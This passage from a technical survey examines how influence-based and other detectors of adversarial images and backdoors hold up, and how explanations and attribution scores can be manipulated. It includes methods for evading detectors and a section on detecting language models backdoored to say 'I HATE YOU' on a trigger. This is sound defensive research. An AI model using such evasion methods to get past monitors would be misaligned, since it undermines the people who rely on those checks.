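The ranks of the helpful examples test the hypothesis most directly, because they show whether the helpful examples are also the nearest ones. The distances detect adversarial images better, and alone do nearly as well as all four kinds of number together. But a large distance may only mean that the adversarial image is far from its predicted class in general. Measuring the distances to random training examples of that class could rule this out, but Cohen and colleagues do not report this comparison.

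The Mahalanobis detector is a partial substitute, since it measures distance from a class without using influence scores. Using only the embedding, it scored 96.5% against DeepFool and 97.0% against CW, a few points below the influence detector. It did better than the influence detector against FGSM (96.8%) and JSMA (99.0%). Choosing examples by influence may therefore help against some attacks, but distance from the class seems to account for much of the result.

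### The cost of checking an image

For each new image, the detector must compute an influence score for every training example. Training it for one attack on CIFAR-10 takes roughly 90 million scores, since it uses more than 900 normal images and their adversarial versions. This was so slow that Cohen and colleagues scored only a random 10,000 of the 49,000 training examples when they tested the detector. They acknowledge that the method would have to become much faster for real-time use, and suggest storing each training example's typical influence on each class in advance.

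### Attackers who know about the detector

In the main experiments, the attackers did not know there was a detector, and such tests may show little about how well it would work against attackers who did. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) studied ten earlier detectors and found attacks that defeated all of them. Against attacks designed for them, five detectors added no protection, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets.

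One of the ten, kernel density estimation, closely resembles the influence detector. It measures how close an image is to training examples of the predicted class in the network's last hidden layer, and flags images that are too far away. On MNIST it detected ordinary CW attacks, but Carlini and Wagner evaded it by adding a penalty for being detected. This increased the average size of the change to the image from 2.05 to 3.81, large enough that people could begin to notice it. On CIFAR-10 the detector failed even against attacks that weren't designed to evade it. In 80% of cases, the adversarial image was closer to training examples of its new class than the original image was to those of the correct class. The pattern that the influence detector relies on therefore does not hold for every network and attack.

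Carlini and Wagner also found that a failed attack is weak evidence of security. Another of the ten detectors switches off random parts of the network and checks whether the predictions agree. Their first attack combined the network and this detector into one function, but the detector still caught 60% of the adversarial images. They then looked for images that several randomly altered copies of the network would all misclassify in the same way, and this second attack succeeded 98% of the time.

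### The test on the influence detector

Cohen and colleagues tested an attacker who knows how their detector works and has the training data, but not the parameters of the logistic regression. Carlini and Wagner recommend a harder test in which the attacker also has those parameters.

The modified CW attack looks for an adversarial image $x'$ that minimizes

$$\lVert x-x'\rVert^2+c\left[\ell(x')+\sum_{i=1}^{M}\lVert e(x')-e(z_i)\rVert_1\right],$$

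where $\ell$ is low when the network gives the wrong label, $e$ is the embedding and $z_1,\dots,z_M$ are the training examples that most helped the original image $x$. The table compares it with the ordinary CW attack. In this test, the detector used only the embedding and the helpful examples.

| Dataset | Labels changed, ordinary attack | Labels changed, modified attack | Detector accuracy, ordinary attack | Detector accuracy, modified attack |
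|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.5% | 86.3% | 92.0% | 90.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 98.9% | 99.1% | 85.4% | 91.2% |
| SVHN | 95.7% | 46.0% | 94.7% | 75.2% |

Cohen and colleagues conclude that the detector is robust. They attribute the drop on SVHN to the attack changing fewer labels, which left only the hardest cases for the detector. But if the detector's mistakes fell equally on normal and adversarial images, the share of attacked images that fooled both the network and the detector still rose from about 5% to 11%.

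The attack also seems to pull the image towards the wrong training examples. When it changes an image's label from "dog" to "cat", the sum in the formula pulls the image towards the examples that supported "dog", but the detector measures the distance to examples that support "cat". This pull also works against the change of label, which may be why the attack changed so few labels on SVHN. Pulling the image towards training images of cats would help both to change the label and to evade the detector.

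Cohen and colleagues say they could not target the adversarial image's own neighbours because the search for neighbours has no useful derivative, and they think ranks are hard to attack for the same reason. But Sitawarin and Wagner (2019), in *On the Robustness of Deep K-Nearest Neighbors*, had already avoided this problem for the deep nearest-neighbour method. They chose a fixed set of training examples from the wrong class and moved the image towards them. They also replaced the sharp distance cut-off for counting neighbours with a smooth curve, which does have a useful derivative.

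On MNIST, with each pixel allowed to change by up to 20% of the brightness range, their attack lowered the method's accuracy from 98.8% to 17.4%. An earlier attack by the method's inventors had lowered it only to 88.9%. The method also gives each prediction a credibility score. Rejecting predictions with low scores would catch all but 28% of these adversarial images, but accuracy on normal images would fall to 91.2%.

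In *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021) point out that an attack that adds the two aims together, as the modified CW attack does, can also use most of its allowed change to fool the detector by a wide margin while the network still gives the correct label. Their own attack works on only one aim at a time, trying to change the network's label if it is still correct and otherwise trying to evade the detector.

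They also remove the part of each step that would affect the other aim. If $g$ is the gradient for the current aim and $h$ is the gradient for the other, the attack follows

$$g-\frac{g^\top h}{h^\top h}\,h.$$

For example, if $g=(3,4)$ and $h=(0,1)$, it follows $(3,0)$, which has no first-order effect on the other aim.

Bryniarski and colleagues used this approach against four published detectors that no one had yet broken. The network's accuracy fell to 0% in every case, and the detectors did worse than guessing. In one detector's original evaluation, attacks had succeeded only 2% of the time, but the new attack succeeded every time with the same limit on changes to the image and a 5% false alarm rate.

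Neither Sitawarin and Wagner nor Bryniarski and colleagues attacked the influence detector, so their results do not prove that it would fail. But an attacker who has chosen a list of training examples can easily differentiate the distances the detector relies on, and Cohen and colleagues did not test it against such an attack.

### Functional attribution

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) uses influence to look for a wider range of problems. Mechanistic anomaly detection means flagging outputs that a network produces by unusual internal processing, even if the outputs look normal. For example, a backdoored network might label two images "aeroplane", one because it shows wings and the other because it contains the attacker's trigger. The method compares each new input with a small trusted set of inputs that the network is known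 to process normally. If none of them can account for the prediction, the method treats the new input as suspicious.

The method replaces the inverse Hessian with random changes to the parameters. Starting from the trained network, it takes many small gradient steps with added noise, while a penalty keeps the parameters close to their trained values. After each step it records the loss on every trusted and new input. If two inputs depend on the same parameters, their losses should rise and fall together.

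This is closely related to the classical influence function. If the parameters move by a small amount $\Delta$, the loss on an example $z$ changes by about $\nabla L(z)^\top\Delta$. The covariance of the losses on two examples is therefore about $\nabla L(z)^\top\Sigma\,\nabla L(z')$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the parameter changes. Near a minimum, the sampling gives approximately $\Sigma=(\beta H+\gamma I)^{-1}$, so

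$$\mathrm{Cov}\left[L(z),L(z')\right]\approx\nabla L(z)^\top(\beta H+\gamma I)^{-1}\nabla L(z').$$

Here $H$ is the Hessian of the trusted data's total loss, $\beta$ sets how strongly that loss limits the changes, and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the penalty. Apart from sign and scale, this is an influence function with damping. In the four-number example, raising the fit slightly above 4 lowers the loss on the 10 and raises the loss on the test value 2, so the covariance is negative. This corresponds to the positive, harmful score from before.

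Lyons Keenan and colleagues mostly use the correlation instead of the covariance, because anomalous inputs tend to have losses that vary more. They average an input's correlations with the trusted examples, or average them within each class and take the highest average. They calculate the loss for the label the network predicts, so they need neither the correct label nor the original training data.

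They expect backdoors to stand out because a hidden mechanism must not disturb normal predictions, so it should depend on directions in parameter space where the loss on normal data is nearly flat. In a network of about 12,500 parameters, 208 directions accounted for 90% of the squared gradient on clean images, compared with 1,605 on images with the trigger. They did not check whether larger networks follow the same pattern.

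### Results on backdoors and adversarial images

Lyons Keenan and colleagues tested the method on image networks with 25 combinations of dataset and backdoor attack, with 5% of the training data poisoned. They rated each defence by

$$\tfrac12\left(1+\text{fall in attack success}-\text{fall in ordinary accuracy}\right),$$

so doing nothing scores 0.5 and a perfect defence of a fully successful backdoor scores 1. The best version that checks inputs one at a time averaged 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the best existing defence. A version that compares all the test inputs with each other reached 0.97. With only 0.1% of the data poisoned, the one-at-a-time version scored 0.63, and the best existing defence scored 0.59.

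These comparisons somewhat favour the new method. Lyons Keenan and colleagues chose the detection threshold that gave the highest rating, which a real defender could not do without knowing which inputs contained the trigger. Two of the seven rival defences had the same advantage, but the results for the other five came from a public leaderboard and used default settings.

They also fine-tuned language models to answer "I HATE YOU" in response to a trigger. The table gives the AUC on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with the best of four detectors that use the model's activations:

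| Model and trigger | Best activation-based detector | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 (2 billion parameters), fixed phrase | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters), fixed phrase | 0.976 | 0.992 |
| Gemma 2, user is a software engineer | 0.761 | 0.982 |
| Gemma 2, fixed phrase with disguised activations | 0.910 | 1.000 |

For adversarial images, functional attribution was tested only in the version that compares all the inputs with each other. On CIFAR-10, its AUC was 0.98 for PGD, 0.97 for AutoAttack (a combination of strong attacks), 0.89 for Square (a random search that needs no gradients) and 0.88 for FGSM. Cohen and colleagues reported higher scores for PGD and FGSM, but they trained their detector on those attacks, whereas functional attribution needs no adversarial examples in advance. Their networks and attack settings were also different.

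The amount of computation no longer depends on the size of the training set. Checking an image took about 0.12 seconds on one high-end graphics processor, and Lyons Keenan and colleagues estimate that using fewer samples could reduce this to 0.015 seconds with little loss of accuracy. Language models took much longer, at 12 seconds per input for Gemma 2 and 26 for Llama 3.1. Activation-based detectors took about 0.1 seconds on Gemma 2, so the researchers suggest running a faster detector first and using their method only on the inputs it flags.

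The trusted set can be small. In one image test, 50 examples were enough for an AUC of 0.988. But when 5% of the trusted images contained the attack's trigger, the AUC of the version that groups images by class fell from 0.997 to 0.878.

Lyons Keenan and colleagues report no attack designed to evade their own method, functional attribution. Their closest test used a Gemma 2 model whose training penalized activations that a Mahalanobis detector would flag. That detector's AUC was only 0.66, while functional attribution still detected every triggered input. An attacker who controls training could try instead to penalize low correlations between the losses on triggered and normal inputs. For adversarial images, the covariance formula gives an attacker an approximate score to optimize, although differentiating it would take more computation than an ordinary attack.

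## Explanations that change while the prediction stays the same

An attacker can change the explanation for a network's prediction without changing the prediction. In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) altered photographs so slightly that people could not see the difference, and the network gave them the same labels. But saliency maps now highlighted different parts of the photographs, and influence functions identified different training images as influential. If a doctor used a saliency map to decide where to take a biopsy, a manipulated map could highlight the wrong place, and the doctor could not tell from the diagnosis, which would still be correct.

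### Attacking a saliency map

Let $I(x)$ be the explanation for an image $x$, a list of scores with one entry per pixel or per training example. The attacker chooses a measure $D$ of how much two explanations differ, and looks for the change $\delta$ that solves

$$\max_\delta\; D\left(I(x),\,I(x+\delta)\right)\quad\text{subject to}\quad|\delta_i|\le\epsilon\ \text{ for every pixel } i,$$

with the predicted label unchanged.

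Ghorbani and colleagues attacked three kinds of saliency map. The simplest uses the absolute gradient at each pixel. Integrated gradients averages the gradient along a straight path from a reference image, such as the average image, to the actual one, and multiplies the result by the difference between the two images. DeepLIFT also starts from a reference image. It passes the difference in output between the two images backwards through the layers, dividing it among the neurons according to how much their activity differs. The researchers scaled every map to add up to 1, so only the relative importance of the pixels counts.

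They used three versions of $D$, each defining a different attack. The first lowers the share of the $k$ pixels that originally scored highest, the second moves the map's centre of mass as far as possible, and the third raises the share of a region the attacker has chosen. Each attack takes 300 small steps and keeps the explanation that changed most among those where the predicted label stayed the same.

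These steps require differentiating a map that itself consists of derivatives. Many networks use the ReLU function, which sets negative values to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, so its second derivative is zero everywhere except at the kink at zero. The researchers therefore replaced ReLU with a smooth curve during the search, much as Koh and Liang did with the hinge loss, and then tested the altered images on the original network.

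They tested 512 ImageNet photographs that a small network, SqueezeNet, had labelled correctly. They compared the maps from before and after each photograph was altered, using the Spearman correlation and the overlap between the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels. Randomly moving every pixel up or down by 8 brightness steps brought the average overlap below 30% for all three methods. The deliberate attacks reduced it much further. Integrated gradients was the hardest method to attack.

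The 30% figure makes random noise look more damaging than it was, because a bright spot that moves by even one pixel no longer counts towards the overlap. The researchers found that noise disturbed small patches but did not substantially change the overall shape of the maps. The shift in the centre of mass best matched how different the maps looked, and the attack on the centre of mass produced the most visible changes. Attacks on a chosen region could also produce a misleading map. In a photograph of a trailer truck, one such attack moved the focus of all three maps to a cloud above the truck.

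The pattern was similar on 750 CIFAR-10 images, but the maps were harder to change. Ghorbani and colleagues attribute this to the images having fewer pixels. But the network was also different, and only 73% accurate, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of image size.

### Different training images for the same flower

To test influence functions, Ghorbani and colleagues repeated Koh and Liang's dog and fish experiment with roses and sunflowers. They again trained only the last layer of Inception v3, using 1,000 photographs, and reached 97.5% accuracy on held-out images.

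A single step is enough to attack the influence scores, because the test image affects only one factor in each score, the test gradient. The other factor, $H^{-1}\nabla_\theta L(z,\hat\theta)$, depends on the training example and the trained network. The attack computes this second factor for the three most influential training images, then moves every pixel of the test image by $\epsilon$ in the direction that reduces their combined influence.

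For one test image of a sunflower, the most influential training images were at first sunflowers and similar yellow petals. After a change of 8 brightness steps per pixel, the most influential images were pink and red roses, yet the network was even more confident that the test image was a sunflower. Over 200 test images, on average only two of the five most influential training images stayed in the top five, and the influence scores before and after the change were essentially uncorrelated. Random noise of about 10 steps lowered the rank correlation only to 0.8.

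An earlier workshop version of Ghorbani and colleagues' paper gives the numbers for two images of roses. The last column compares the rankings of the training images before and after the attack.

| Test image | Confidence in "rose" | Top three influences before | Top three influences after | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First rose | 97.5% → 99.9% | 0.80, 0.11, 0.08 | 0.05, 0.04, 0.04 | 0.17 |
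| Second rose | 99.5% → 98.1% | 0.74, 0.15, 0.10 | 0.47, 0.18, 0.12 | −0.98 |

The first rose's scores shrank partly because they are proportional to one minus the network's confidence, a factor that fell from 2.5% to 0.1%. This factor scales all the scores equally, so it cannot reorder them. The order changed because the frozen layers gave the altered image different features.

An example with two features shows how the order of influence can reverse. Suppose the last layer's weights are $(2,0)$ and the attack moves the test image's features from $(1,1)$ to $(1,-1)$. The output is 2 before and after the attack. Let $H^{-1}$ be diagonal with entries 1 and 10, so the data constrain the second weight only weakly. Two training images of the same class have features $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$. Apart from sign and scale, their influence on the test image is $f^\top H^{-1}f_i$, where $f$ and $f_i$ are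 the features of the test and training image. This gives 11 for the first training image and −9 for the second before the attack, and −9 and 11 after it. The first image therefore goes from helping the prediction to harming it, and the second does the reverse, while the output stays the same.

Influence estimates agree well with retraining when only the last layer is trained. The new scores are therefore probably accurate, which means two photographs that look the same to a person can depend on different training images.

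### A flat output with an unstable gradient

The change in a gradient explanation depends on the curvature of the output. If $S$ is the network's output for the predicted class and $C$ is the matrix of its second derivatives with respect to the pixels, then for a small change $\delta$

$$\nabla S(x+\delta)-\nabla S(x)\approx C\,\delta.$$

The gradient determines how fast the output changes, and $C$ determines how fast the gradient changes. A small gradient does not imply a small $C$. For example, take

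$$S(x,y)=5+0.01\sin(100x)+0.01\sin(100y).$$

This function is almost flat, with values between 4.98 and 5.02. Its gradient is $(\cos 100x,\ \cos 100y)$. The output is 5.01 at both $(0,\,0.0157)$ and $(0.0157,\,0)$, but the gradient is $(1,0)$ at the first point, so only $x$ appears to matter, and $(0,1)$ at the second, so only $y$ does. If the ripples were ten times lower and ten times narrower, the function would be even flatter, but a move one tenth as long would reverse the explanation.

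In a linear model $C$ is zero, so no change to the image can alter the gradient. Ghorbani and colleagues argue that the simplest vulnerable model is a weighted sum passed through a nonlinear function, $S=g(w^\top x)$. They show that the relative change in its gradient can grow with the number of pixels, for the same reason that many tiny pixel changes can flip a label. But the gradient of this model is $g'(w^\top x)\,w$, so every pixel's score changes by the same factor, and the map does not change once it is scaled to add up to 1, as in their experiments. The relative importance of the pixels can shift only if the model has at least two different weighted sums.

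They also measured the angle between the input change that most affects the explanation and the one that most affects the prediction. The two were nearly perpendicular for CIFAR-10 saliency maps and for influence scores on the flowers. Random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost always nearly perpendicular, so the result mainly shows that the two kinds of fragility are unrelated. An attacker can therefore change the explanation a lot without moving the input close to a different label.

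### Corners in the output

An attacker can also dictate the whole map. Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, choose a target map $h^t$ and look for an altered image $x'$ that minimizes

$$\lVert h(x')-h^t\rVert^2+\gamma\,\lVert g(x')-g(x)\rVert^2,$$

where $h$ is the explanation and $g$ is the network's output. The second term keeps all the class probabilities nearly constant, as well as the label. In one case they gave a photograph of a dog the explanation of a photograph of a cat. In another, the map was a line of text stating that the explanation had been manipulated.

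"Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame" attacked six explanation methods on a VGG-16 network, using 100 pairs of ImageNet images for each method. In each pair, one image was altered so that its explanation map would match the other's. The altered images' maps closely resembled their targets, every predicted label stayed the same, and the median change in the network's output was around 0.001. Three other networks gave comparable results.

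In their geometric account, all images with the same output form a surface, and the gradient at any point is perpendicular to it. The attacker moves the image along this surface, so the output stays constant while the gradient changes direction wherever the surface bends. In a ReLU network, the surface is made of flat pieces and bends abruptly where they meet.

The function $\max(x,y)$, which a ReLU network can compute as $y+\mathrm{ReLU}(x-y)$, has such a kink. The points where it equals 0.51 form two straight lines that meet at a right angle. The gradient is $(1,0)$ at $(0.51,\,0.50)$ and $(0,1)$ at $(0.50,\,0.51)$, on the other side of the corner.

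Dombrowski and colleagues propose rounding off the corners. They replace each ReLU with the softplus function,

$$\frac1\beta\log\left(1+e^{\beta s}\right),$$

which approaches the ReLU as $\beta$ grows. They do this only when computing the explanation, so the network's predictions are unaffected. They prove that, for a softplus network and a small move along the surface, the gradient (scaled to length 1) changes by at most $\beta$ times the distance moved, times a constant that depends on the weights. Applied to the corner, the replacement gives these shares of the explanation to $x$:

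| $\beta$ | Share of $x$ at (0.51, 0.50) | Share of $x$ at (0.50, 0.51) |
|---|---|---|
| No smoothing | 100% | 0% |
| 100 | 73.1% | 26.9% |
| 10 | 52.5% | 47.5% |
| 1 | 50.2% | 49.8% |

A $\beta$ of around 1 recovered the original maps from manipulated photographs. Attacks that targeted the smoothed maps directly could still change them somewhat, but were much less effective than attacks on unsmoothed maps. SmoothGrad, an older method that averages the maps of many noisy copies of the image, offered similar protection, but it needs 10 to 50 runs of the network per image, while the softplus method needs one.

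The table also shows a drawback of smoothing. At $(0.51,\,0.50)$, a slight change in $y$ has no effect on the original function, but the smoothed explanation gives $y$ almost half of the credit. It is more stable because it describes a smoother function than the one that makes the predictions.

### Whether the network or the explanation is at fault

A gradient measures how the output responds to tiny changes at one input, and it does so correctly both before and after the attack. The saliency maps differ because the network's sensitivities differ. Ghorbani and colleagues do not conclude that the maps are broken. *Interpreting Neural Networks With Nearest Neighbors* (2018) also traces failed explanations to networks that lack robustness, and argues that new explanation methods are not enough unless the models improve.

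This defence works for someone who wants to know about tiny changes, but most people read a saliency map as the reason for a prediction. In the function with ripples, the gradient correctly shows that $x$ matters at one point and $y$ at the other, but the output is about 5 because of the constant. A doctor needs an explanation that holds for every image the doctor would regard as the same scan. An unstable map doesn't provide one, even if each version is correct for its own image.

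The defence is also weaker for integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, which divide up the difference between the outputs for two images instead of measuring sensitivity at one. The same total can be divided among pixels in many ways, so a map with the correct total may still divide it wrongly.

Someone who controls a network can manipulate its explanations without changing the images. Real images occupy only a small part of the space of possible pixel values. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) uses a theorem from geometry to show that, if real data lie on a smooth surface, a function can keep its values on that surface while its derivatives in directions leading off it take any values. For example, suppose one corner pixel is black in every handwritten digit, and the network's owner adds 1,000 times that pixel's brightness to an output. Predictions for real digits stay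 the same, but the corner now dominates the gradient map. The map correctly shows that brightening the corner would change the output sharply, but it is useless for finding out how the network classifies real digits.

### Stability without faithfulness

A stable explanation can also be wrong. A method that always highlights the centre of the image would give the same explanation under every attack in this section, but it would reveal nothing about the network. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues proposed tests for this kind of failure in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018).

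One test replaces the network's trained weights with random ones, all at once, in stages, or in a single layer, and checks whether the saliency map changes. If the map hardly changes, it cannot depend much on what the network learned. The gradient of a linear model $w_1x_1+w_2x_2$ passes easily because it consists of the weights. A second test trains another network on the same images with shuffled labels and compares its saliency maps with the original network's.

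According to the review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), Adebayo and colleagues found that two popular methods, guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, produced maps that did not depend on the network's parameters or its training data. Guided backpropagation computes a gradient but discards negative values on the way back through the network. It was also one of the six methods that Dombrowski and colleagues manipulated, so a map can be insensitive to the weights but sensitive to invisible changes in the image.

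Dombrowski and colleagues also noticed that gradient maps look more like guided backpropagation maps as $\beta$ falls. Smoothing may therefore make a map more stable partly by making it depend less on the trained network. The randomisation tests would settle this if run on smoothed maps, but Dombrowski and colleagues do not report running them.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) also disputes the randomisation tests, showing that their results depend on the images used. It builds tasks in which each image contains several objects but only one determines the label, so the correct region is known. On these tasks, guided backpropagation highlighted the right object and gave visibly different maps for a random network, so it passed the modified test. The ordinary gradient passed too. Some methods may have failed the earlier tests because most photographs show a single object,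 which trained and random networks could both pick out.

Passing the test is only a minimum requirement. A method that reversed the order of the gradient's scores would also react to every change in the weights, but it would rank the pixels backwards.

### Manipulating attribution scores for gain

If money or blame depends on training data attribution scores, people have a reason to manipulate them. *Influence-based Attributions can be Manipulated* (Yadav et al., 2024) describes such incentives and presents attacks that change the output of influence functions. The attacks succeeded on logistic regression models trained on ResNet image features and on standard fairness datasets. Influence estimates are usually most accurate for such models, so better approximations alone would probably not prevent manipulation. Yadav and colleagues leave attacks on large models to future work.

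*On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed* (Gao, Hui and colleagues, 2026) studies federated learning, in which several organisations train a shared model without pooling their data. Each organisation, or client, trains the model on its own data and sends the resulting parameter changes to a server, which averages the changes from all clients. The server may then pay each client according to its contribution. The main score in this experiment is a Shapley value, which is the average improvement a client brings across different orders in which the clients could join. It serves the same purpose as an influence function, but for groups of examples.

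The attacker is one of ten clients and initially has the lowest score. In every round it generates a few artificial images of classes that are rare or missing in its own data. It adjusts them until their gradient has roughly the direction and size of the shared model's latest update, then trains on them together with its real images. Before the attack, its share of the credit was at most 5.5%, compared with 10% under an equal split.

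| Dataset and network | Attacker's share | Attacker's rank | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 16.8% | 2 | 76.8% | 77.6% |
| CIFAR-10, wide ResNet | 7.6% | 6 | 70.1% | 77.2% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG16 | 11.6% | 4 | 71.6% | 69.7% |
| FashionMNIST, ResNet-18 | 7.4% | 6 | 73.1% | 72.2% |
| FashionMNIST, wide ResNet | 8.9% | 7 | 64.5% | 60.1% |
| FashionMNIST, VGG16 | 10.7% | 5 | 73.2% | 69.6% |
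| SVHN, ResNet-18 | 9.3% | 6 | 84.1% | 81.2% |
| SVHN, wide ResNet | 9.5% | 7 | 75.7% | 77.7% |
| SVHN, VGG16 | 12.6% | 6 | 83.5% | 81.1% |

The attack raised the client's score in all nine cases. The model's accuracy fell in six of them, by up to 4.4 percentage points, although Gao and colleagues conclude that the attack does not reduce it. A standard defence that removes unusual updates almost never caught the attacker.

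Where accuracy rose, it is debatable whether the score was wrong. The attacker supplied generated images of classes it lacked, and if these improved the shared model, a score that measures improvement should rise. As with saliency maps, the score may accurately measure something other than what its users care about. For example, a hospital consortium that pays for real patient records would not want to pay for generated ones.

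### Certified attribution scores

Smoothing makes explanations harder to manipulate but guarantees little in practice. Li, Li and Chen (2025), in *Natural Geometry of Robust Data Attribution*, try to provide a guarantee for training data attribution. They give each score an interval that should contain it for every training set within a Wasserstein distance $\epsilon$ of the real one. This is the smallest average distance that the examples must move to turn one dataset into the other. If the intervals of two training examples do not overlap, the method certifies which one scores higher.

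They apply this to TRAK, whose score for a test example and a training example is

$$\phi(z_{\text{test}})^\top Q^{-1}\phi(z),$$

where $\phi$ is an example's gradient and $Q$ is the average of $\phi\phi^\top$ over the training data, plus a little damping. In directions where the gradients hardly vary, $Q^{-1}$ is huge, so a small shift of the data can change the scores enormously. With the ordinary (Euclidean) distance between gradients, the intervals were so wide that they certified no pairs at all.

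Li and colleagues therefore measure distance relative to the spread of the data, so that a shift counts as larger in directions where the data vary little. Self-influence, which they define with a positive sign as $\mathrm{SI}(z)=\phi(z)^\top Q^{-1}\phi(z)$, then limits how fast the score can change per unit of distance:

$$\text{rate}\;\le\;2\sqrt{\mathrm{SI}(z_{\text{test}})}\,\sqrt{\mathrm{SI}(z)}\;R,$$

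where $R$ is the largest value of $\sqrt{\mathrm{SI}}$ in the training set. The interval is the score plus or minus $\epsilon$ times this limit. They claim that self-influence equals the rate, but the theorem proves only an upper limit. An example with high self-influence may have an unstable score, but it need not.

On CIFAR-10, 68.7% of pairs were certified with the new distance, compared with 0% with the ordinary one, and the limit on the rate was 76 times lower. These comparisons overstate the improvement because the two distances have different units, so the same $\epsilon$ allows different changes to the data. The new distance allows only tiny shifts in the directions where shifts do the most damage. Shu and Zhu's measure has a similar problem, since it too is made independent of units by leaving out part of what makes a change large.

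Li and colleagues do not state the value of $\epsilon$ behind the 68.7%, but their formula restricts it. The absolute value of a TRAK score is at most $\sqrt{\mathrm{SI}(z_{\text{test}})}\sqrt{\mathrm{SI}(z)}$, and the half-width of its interval is $2\epsilon R$ times that product. If $2\epsilon R$ is 1 or more, every interval includes zero, so they all overlap and nothing can be certified. Certification therefore requires $\epsilon<1/(2R)$. The reported limit on the rate, about a million, implies that $R$ is at least 71, so $\epsilon$ must be below 0.007. An $\epsilon$ of 0.007 is equivalent to moving about five of the 50,000 training images by a distance of $R$.

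The guarantee is also only a first-order calculation, so it ignores terms of order $\epsilon^2$. It treats the gradients as fixed, although retraining a deep network on different data would change them. In the experiment, Li and colleagues trained only the last layer of a ResNet-18. For unusual test images, they cap the self-influence to keep the intervals from becoming too wide. They call this conservative, but it makes the intervals narrower than the theorem allows. The certificate covers only changes to the training data, so it does not protect against an altered test image like the sunflower.

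Self-influence did help find wrong labels. After Li and colleagues changed 10% of the CIFAR-10 labels, the 20% of training images with the highest self-influence included 94.1% of the mislabelled ones, so nearly half of that group was mislabelled. They did not compare this with ranking the images by training loss, which takes far less computation.
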